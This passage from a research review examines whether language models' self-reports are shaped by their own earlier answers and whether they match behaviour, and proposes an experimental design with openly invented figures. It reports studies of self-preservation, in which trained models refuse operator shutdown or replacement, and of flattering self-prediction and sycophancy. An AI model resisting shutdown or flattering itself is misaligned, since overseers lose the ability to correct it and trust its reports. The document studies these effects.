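To see how a model uses the record of its earlier answer, Armstrong took many conversations in which that answer was "No" and added the same amount of the shared direction to each, to make the record more like that of a "yes". In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this moved the second answer towards "no" for 96% of questions. Only a few of the questions are natural opposites of each other, so the model seems to have treated an earlier "yes" as a reason to say "no" almost regardless of the topic.

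This reversal depended on the system prompt. When Armstrong changed the model's role from survey respondent, as in the main experiment, to helpful assistant, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The weights, questions and inserted answers were the same. Keeping the survey role but asking for "True" or "False" gave 18%, so the role mattered much more than the answer words.

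The change was also visible inside the network. Armstrong identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to the coupling under the survey prompt. Under the assistant prompt, the same heads reduced the coupling, contributing −70% of it. Five other models were much more stable. Their ten heads still accounted for 52% to 88% of the coupling after the prompt changed, and the share of positive pairs changed by at most 17 percentage points.

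Armstrong doesn't explain why the survey role had this effect. Survey respondents usually give a mixture of answers, and a model that predicts a mixture might lean towards "no" after a "yes", much as GPT-4o avoided digits it had already named. Researchers could test this by giving the model long runs of survey questions and checking whether it balances its answers.

Instruction tuning changed the response too, as Armstrong found in three families of models for which he had both versions.

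| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions where more of the direction pushes towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% |

The last two models share a base model, so the gap between 14% and 96% must come from post-training. The base models tended to repeat themselves, while the instruction-tuned ones responded differently from question to question. Three families are too few to say how general this is, and a coupling measured in one release may have a different sign in the next.

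The ten most important heads also accounted for less of the coupling in larger models. They accounted for all of it in the smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% in those with 70 billion parameters or more. A circuit found in a small open model may therefore be only part of the mechanism in a large commercial one.

### What else the removal changes

Removing the shared direction could cause the loss of coupling simply by damaging the model in general, so Armstrong measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but in Gemma-2-27B it rose 15-fold, and that model's score on the MMLU exam fell by 23 percentage points.

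Most of the damage came from changing the activations of the first token in the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to that token, whatever it is, and its activations contain a few extremely large values. When Armstrong left them unchanged, the removal worked about as well, and perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

Questions asked alone are a more revealing check, because removing a direction that recorded only the earlier answer should not affect them. When the direction was removed but the first token was left unchanged, 16 models still favored the same answer, yes or no, on at least 90% of these questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so on 78%, Qwen3-4B on 66% and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. In the two Qwen3 models, the log-odds shifted by 10.8 and 8.6 on average, almost as much as their typical confidence in an answer.

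Armstrong concludes that the direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. He removed it at the second question as well as at the first answer, so the removal may erase the record of the earlier "yes", or it may weaken the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give. The second explanation is most plausible in the two Qwen3 models and least plausible where single answers hardly changed. Removing the direction only at the first answer, and at one layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling. This narrower test doesn't show which explanation is right, because some of the information had already reached later tokens by that layer.

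### What a version with trait questions would need

Inserting a one-word answer leaves the model in the same internal state as sampling it would, but the model may hardly ever give one of the two answers on its own. According to *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), models settle on an answer internally before any of it is visible, so an inserted answer can contradict the one already chosen. As with the question-order test, the remedy is to use only trait questions that the model answers both ways in fresh sessions. Longer replies and ratings on a scale would still need separate tests.

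Armstrong could ask the same question about 30 foods, but a version about the model's own traits would have only one subject, the model itself. It would therefore have to use many traits, with several questions about each, and test its predictions on traits left out of the analysis. It should also use the default assistant prompt, since the survey role can reverse the result.

Because of the shared direction, a general tendency to say yes is an obvious alternative explanation, so reverse-scored questions would be essential. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) describes a questionnaire with two pairs of logically inconsistent statements, which detect a model that agrees with everything. One wave of that study covered 82 base and 101 post-trained models. Each statement was presented in a separate conversation, so the answers could provide a baseline but couldn't show how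 one answer affects the next.

Researchers would also need absurd questions as controls. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, changed models' activations and checked whether this just made the models say "yes" more often. It mostly didn't on unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but the rate of "yes" rose much further on absurd questions closer to the topic of the experiment. A question about snakes would therefore be a poor control for an experiment on patience, and asking whether the model has ever lost its temper in a supermarket would be a better one.

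Editing activations could also help measure the ownership effect. Li and colleagues found an internal mark on the model's own turns in 13 of 25 models. They edited this mark in six models, leaving the conversation's wording unchanged, by replacing a few components of the activations with the values they would have had if the user had written the text. All six models then stopped claiming the text as their own, although they could still report the last number in it and multiply two unrelated numbers. If the same edit to "Yes, I dislike conflict" weakened that answer's influence on the next self-report, the lost influence would be an ownership effect.

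However, the mark can depend on a formatting detail. The chat format of Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's earlier turns. When Li and colleagues left this section out and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability that it claimed its own text fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Anyone who inserts answers by hand could remove the mark by accident.

### Measurements on questions about the model

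Nobody seems to have published a version of Armstrong's experiment that uses trait questions, but some studies have looked at activations while models described themselves. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during ten-turn conversations. They compared each rating with how strongly the model's activations pointed in a matching direction. Asking for a rating moved this internal measure by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. Where rating and measure were reliably related, the measure explained 2% of the variation in ratings when taken before the question and about 14% when taken after it.

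Being asked a question therefore has its own effect. Armstrong's subtraction removes this effect because both conversations contain the same question. Martorell and Bianchi deleted every rating from the history, so they couldn't test whether one rating affects the next. Their study would test this directly if it kept the rating and set it to 2 or 8.

They also found that a model's rating of its own state correlated with its rating of the user's state almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant". A version of the experiment about traits should therefore include the same questions about someone else. If answering "Yes, I am patient" makes the model as likely to call the user patient as to call itself patient, the effect has little to do with how the model sees itself.

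In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how the activations of Gemma 3 27B separated factual from non-factual answers. They replayed a conversation about AI consciousness as though Gemma had taken part in it. At the start, the activations grouped "No" to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) with factual answers. By the end, the activations grouped "Yes" with factual answers instead. Gemma's agreement with the researchers' answer key on such questions fell from 86% to 36%, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

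The change seemed to follow the role the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the grouping switched with the speaker. A story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues also found that adding the same direction could move answers in opposite ways at different points of a conversation, so Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is not the only model in which a direction's effect depends on context. But the replayed conversation included the user's messages, which may have caused much of the change.

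The closest test so far is a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). It gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious. As a model writes, it uses intermediate results stored for every earlier token. The researchers shifted these results by about 15% towards the default assistant character, only at the assistant's tokens, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, a score for how far the model had left the assistant character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9 with the edit.

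This is direct evidence that a model's self-reports can depend on the activations stored for its own earlier turns. It comes from one model and one conversation, and the researchers call it preliminary. The edit may also have worked just by adding "assistant" to the stored activations, in which case editing the user's turns in the same way might have had the same effect.

*The Assistant Axis* suggests that in ordinary conversations the user's words affect the next reply more than the model's own earlier statements do. Across thousands of messages, the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the default assistant. The researchers conclude that this closeness depends most on that message, and less on how close the model was before. But users respond to the model's last reply, so an earlier self-description could still affect later replies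 indirectly by changing what the user asks next.

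## Comparing self-reports with behaviour, and a design that separates the causes

Editing a model's activations can reveal what a self-report depends on, but not whether the report is true. To check its truth, researchers ask a model how it acts in a situation, put it in that situation, and compare its answer with its behaviour. The result depends a great deal on whether the question and the test take place in the same conversation.

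### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison with 11 models and four tasks. One task measured risk-taking with a card game, and another measured sycophancy with questions on which others disagreed with the model. The honesty task had the models answer questions and rate their confidence twice, and the implicit bias task had them pair words with social groups.

Before each task, the model rated its attitudes and intentions towards the behaviour the task measured, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. In people, such specific intentions predict behaviour better than broad personality traits do. Each model completed about 54 runs, which varied in temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The table gives the correlations across those runs, averaged over the models. Its last column shows how well behaviour in the shared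 conversation predicted behaviour in the separate one.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, one conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation for the first three tasks averaged 0.40, which is about what studies of people find. A standard personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

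When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The models' self-reports on sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questionnaire must therefore have changed how the models behaved when it was in the same conversation.

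Agreement between a model's self-report and its behaviour in the same conversation is ambiguous, because a model that writes that it will hold its position may then hold it just to be consistent with what it wrote. Models can easily match their actions to their earlier statements. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models explicitly labelled their decision before acting, and the action contradicted the label in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

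The questions alone could also have affected the model's behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. Moving the questionnaire to another conversation removes both the questions and the answers. Hiding only the answers, as in the latitude experiment, would show whether the questions or the answers mattered.

The link across separate conversations was strongest for implicit bias, where training seems to determine the behaviour almost completely. But the link was inverse, as runs in which a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped pairings. A researcher could reverse such a self-report to predict behaviour, but it isn't self-knowledge. Honesty is a better candidate for self-knowledge because its link was positive and mostly persisted across separate conversations.

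Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the largest Qwen model's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge, though, because every run used the same weights and changing the random seed doesn't change the model's disposition. A model that gave way to users 30% of the time in every run and always reported 30% would be perfectly accurate, but its reports and behaviour wouldn't vary between runs, so there would be no correlation to find. A fairer test compares different models, or different situations that one model handles differently.

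### Stable descriptions of AI assistants in general

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared 25 models with each other. He wrote 300 questions measuring five traits, asking about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. About half of the direct statements among them were reverse-scored. Each model answered every question 30 times, always in a new conversation, so no earlier answer could influence a later one. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same traits.

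The self-reports were very stable, and questions about the same trait gave consistent results. But the average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the low average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models.

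A commitment effect can't have produced this stability, because the conversations were separate. The stability probably comes from something like a stock phrase, which post-training taught the models without making their behaviour match it. Contreras suggests a mechanism of this kind.

Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model. They used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 models did things like give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. They also had each model predict its own rates for each situation, and asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

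| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | +0.35 |

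More information improved the predictions, but models predicted no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The last row is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it seems, because averaging several models' predictions removes some of the noise in each one. A fairer test is to compare how well a single model's predictions fit its own behaviour with how well they fit that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so hardly any of the accuracy was specific to the model.

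In some tests, a model had little to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. For instance, all the models found the same exam subjects hard. In other tests, such as those on breaking a company's policies, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model, but the model still failed to predict it.

Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

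Training can improve such predictions, but it can also change the behaviour they describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's answers. Each was trained on data about itself and, as a control, on data about the other. A model trained on data about itself did no better than the other model trained on the same data, so what it learned came from the data rather than from special access to its own workings.

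Self-reports predict some behaviour across conversations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. In separate queries, the models advised users on which recipient to give to, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

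These preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. When a correct answer would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On longer, multi-step tasks, Slama and colleagues found no effect. Choosing which of two charities to recommend is very similar to choosing which one you prefer, so the near-perfect match may show mainly that models answer similar questions in similar ways. The match is still good evidence that some stated preferences are stable without relying on the conversation history.

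### Changing the self-description

If self-reports guide behaviour, changing a model's self-description should change what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to play an agreeable character and measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a user's conflicting opinion. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable (regression coefficient 3.95), but their sycophancy barely changed (0.03, indistinguishable from zero).

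When models were not assigned characters, only about 24% of the links between their self-rated traits and their behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Han and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models describe themselves more consistently without making their behaviour match those descriptions.

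The later study of 11 models by Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 characters, described in more detail, and asked about specific intentions. Assigning a character made self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. It did not restore the match between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it, and it weakened the match for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38. With a character description in the system prompt, a model can therefore report a consistent personality that has little to do with how it acts.

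In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had each model rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, then put that ranking in the system prompt as an instruction while the model chose between actions in moral dilemmas. If models acted to fit what they had said, their choices should have moved towards the ranking. A few models' choices did, but many models' choices moved away from it, including those of every Claude model tested.

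This counts against a general rule that models behave according to any self-description in their context. But a ranking of 16 abstract values gives little guidance in a particular dilemma, and Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same method worked better with three values than with six. The ranking also came as an instruction in the system prompt. A specific statement in the model's own turn, such as "I don't back down when I'm right", might have more effect on how the model handles the next dispute.

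### Self-concepts installed by training

Changing the weights had a larger effect in Hao and Ho (2026), *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained copies of five open models, each to hold one of five beliefs about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, the model family, its goal or its preferences. A model trained on the first belief, for example, might learn that it is a particular file of weights and ends when no copy of that file exists. Each model learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues. The researchers wrote 100 questions, Claude Opus 5 paraphrased them, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers from definitions of the beliefs.

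Hao and Ho filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so the dialogues described what the model was but included no statement that it should mind being deleted. They then tested the trained models on new scenarios in separate conversations. In one set, an operator proposed to replace or end one of the five things, and the model had to approve or decline.

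| What the model learned that it is | Rise in refusals when the operator proposed to end that thing |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points |
| The running process | 52 points |
| Its model family | 27 points |
| Its goal | 8 points |
| Its preferences | 24 points |

Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when the change affected something the model had not learned to identify with, so resistance to change did not rise in every case. The models' answers also followed the details of the definitions. Models trained to identify with their weights approved of being shut down and deleted in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over the work, and in 18% if an unrelated model would.

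This is good evidence that a self-description can shape later choices that the training never mentioned. The description was in the weights, not in the conversation, so this isn't a commitment effect. The models also hadn't come up with the descriptions themselves. Character inference could still explain the result, since a speaker who believes that deleting a file would end their existence will usually object to deleting it.

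The contrast with the assigned characters is smaller than it seems. Hao and Ho measured what models chose in hypothetical scenarios, which is closer to a self-report than to an action, while Han and colleagues measured whether a model gave in. Hao and Ho also trained each copy only once, and some of their baselines are weak. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b's baseline refusal rate is based on only 9 of 64 responses about replacing its weights, because the rest reached no decision.

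### Asking a model what influenced it

A model's explanation of its answer is also a self-report, and giving the answer first might change the explanation. After writing an estimate, a model could defend it by denying that anything in the prompt biased the estimate. *The Self-Report Inversion*, a small study from May 2026, tested this on two Claude models with 30 questions about quantities. Each prompt contained a misleading number, such as a claim that Senegal has 54 million people (the true figure is about 18 million). The models listed possible influences on their estimate either just before or just after giving it.

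The order made almost no difference, but the wording of the question seemed to matter a lot. The table shows how often the models named the misleading number.

| Question | Asked before the estimate | Asked after the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What could bias your estimate? | 100% | 99.4% |
| What actually changed your estimate? | 8.9% | 5.0% |

A model can correctly answer that a misleading number *could* bias an estimate even if the number had no effect on its own estimate. The second question is about the model's own answer, and answering it carefully requires comparing that answer with what the model would have written without the number.

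Much of the fall from about 100% to under 10% comes from a change in the scoring rule. In the first experiment, a response counted if it named the number as a possible influence, while in the second it had to state that the number had changed the estimate. Under the first rule, between 42% and 79% of a sample of responses from the second experiment counted, depending on the group. This is still below the first experiment's rate, so the wording also changed what the models wrote.

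As a test of commitment, the study is weak. With the first question, nearly every response named the number, which left no room for the order to matter. With the second, the gap of 3.9 points between two sets of 180 responses is within the range of chance. The misleading number also shifted the typical estimate noticeably in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question, and in 7 of those the model simply repeated the number as its answer. (The paper's introduction still describes a consistent effect of order, which its own results contradict.)

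Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran a much larger test of whether models can identify what influenced their answers. They asked 11 frontier models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked the same questions several times without the suggestion. If a model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion but rarely without it, they counted the suggestion as an influence.

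Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of real influences. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Training on examples labelled by this removal test raised the accuracy of four small open models to between 85% and 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. When these models were trained only to mention the influence in their reasoning, they left it out of the final answer.

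The same method would work on a model's earlier self-reports. Researchers could remove "Yes, I dislike conflict" from the conversation history and check whether the later answer changes. They could then compare the result with the model's answer when asked whether it relied on that statement.

### A combined design

Each of these studies leaves out a comparison that another one makes. A single experiment could make all of these comparisons. The numbers below are invented to show how it would work.

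Suppose the first question is "Do you dislike conflict?" and the second is "Do you let small disagreements go?" The model needs to answer each one sometimes yes and sometimes no in fresh sessions, because an answer that never varies can't predict differences in behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent strongly promised to follow its rules in every run, but agents still broke them in between 2.9% and 6.2% of the runs, so the promises couldn't be used to predict which runs those would be.

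The researchers would ask the first question in about 400 new conversations, let the model answer in one word, and then ask the second question in each conversation. If the model writes no reasoning before its first answer, random sampling alone determines whether that answer is "yes" or "no". Using the model's own answers also avoids the problem that models sometimes recognise inserted text.

The other conditions also need 200 runs each. In two of them, the user's message quotes the same question and answer but credits them to another model. A third condition uses a neutral exchange of the same length on a different topic, to test whether any earlier conversation would have the same effect.

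| Before the second question | Invented share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh session) | 60% |
| Neutral filler | 61% |
| The model's own "yes" | 85% |
| The model's own "no" | 35% |
| Another model's "yes" | 63% |
| Another model's "no" | 57% |

The model's own answers make a difference of 50 percentage points. To find the margin of error, we calculate p(1 − p)/200 for each of the two shares, add the results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. For 85% and 35%, this gives 0.083, or about 8 points either way.

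When the answers are credited to another model, the difference is 6 points, plus or minus 10, which is consistent with no effect. The ownership effect is the gap between the two differences, 44 points, plus or minus 13 (the margins combine as the square root of 8.3² + 9.6²). In log-odds, the coupling is 2.35 for the model's own answers and 0.25 for those credited to another model.

If the invented model says "yes" to the first question half the time, its second answer after its own answers averages 60%, the same as in a fresh session, so it passes the first check on coherent updating. A model that copied its first answer half the time would give 80% and 30%, which is hard to tell apart from 85% and 35% with this many runs.

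The reverse-scored question shows whether the model is just copying its earlier answer. Suppose the researchers replace the second question with "Do you enjoy a heated argument?", and the model says "yes" in 18% of runs after its own "yes" and in 62% after its own "no". The difference is −44 percentage points, plus or minus 9, whereas copying would have made it positive.

Quoting an answer in the user's message also changes its place in the conversation, so the 44 points may include an effect of position. Another pair of conditions could keep the quotation in the user's message but attribute it to the model in an earlier session. If those answers made a 30-point difference, then 24 of the 44 points would come from who the answer is attributed to, and the other 20 from moving it out of the model's own turn.

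Real ownership effects may be much smaller than the invented one, as they were in most of the newer models that Wang and Koch tested. Nikeghbal and colleagues' note about authorship made models change their answers only 7.1 points more often. With 200 runs per condition, the design would probably miss an effect of that size, and it would need about 1,600 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The margins also cover only random variation for this one pair of questions. To draw conclusions about self-reports in general, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many traits and measure how much the results vary from trait to trait.

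### Adding forecasts and behaviour

So far, the design shows what changes a self-report but not which version is accurate. To test accuracy, the researchers also ask the model to forecast how often it will abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it, in each of four subjects. The model makes these forecasts in a fresh session, after its own "yes" to a question about whether it dislikes conflict, and after its own "no". The researchers then measure the actual rates in new conversations that contain no self-reports.

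| Subject | Measured rate | Forecast, fresh session | Forecast after own "yes" | Forecast after own "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Chemistry | 40% | 35% | 55% | 15% |
| History | 50% | 55% | 75% | 35% |
| Law | 70% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Average error, ignoring direction | | 7.5 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average error, with direction | | 0 | +20 points | −20 points |

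All three sets of forecasts have the same correlation with the measured rates, 0.92, because the earlier answer moved every forecast by the same amount. A study that reported only correlations would miss the commitment effect entirely. Blandfort and Pawar reported the average error and its direction as well, and this design needs both. (With 200 runs per subject, chance alone would make even a perfect forecast miss by two or three points.)

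An error of 7.5 points in a fresh session doesn't yet show self-knowledge. The researchers would also have to ask the same model to predict how AI agents in general behave, and ask other models to predict their own behaviour. If those forecasts matched this model's behaviour as closely as its forecast about itself did, that forecast would contain nothing specific to it.

The last step is to run the disputes in the same conversations as the self-reports. Suppose the model abandons 65% of its correct answers after its own "yes" and 25% after its own "no", matching its average forecast in each case, but abandons an average of 45% in fresh sessions. Both forecasts are then 20 points off for new conversations. Testing the model in a single conversation would make either forecast look perfectly accurate, because the model would have acted to fit what it said.

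Different results would point to different explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own "yes" and own "no" lead to similar answers; forecasts beat those about AI agents in general and those from other models | Self-knowledge |
| Own "yes" and own "no" lead to similar answers; forecasts are no better than the general ones | Stock phrase |
| Large difference after own answers, small after credited ones; reversed on reverse-scored questions | Character inference or a habit of consistency |
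| Similar difference after own and credited answers; same direction on reverse-scored questions | Copying |
| Similar difference after own and credited answers; reversed on reverse-scored questions | The model uses the content of the answer, whoever gave it |
| Neutral filler changes the answers as much as a self-report does | An effect of having any earlier conversation |

The invented results fit the third row. The question about haggling could separate that row's two explanations, because only character inference predicts a clear shift in the answer.

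Real results may well fit more than one row. In a fresh session, a model could forecast its behaviour better than any of the controls, yet its forecast could still move 20 points after a single "yes". Such a model would have some self-knowledge, but it would be best to ask for the forecast before the model has said anything else about itself.
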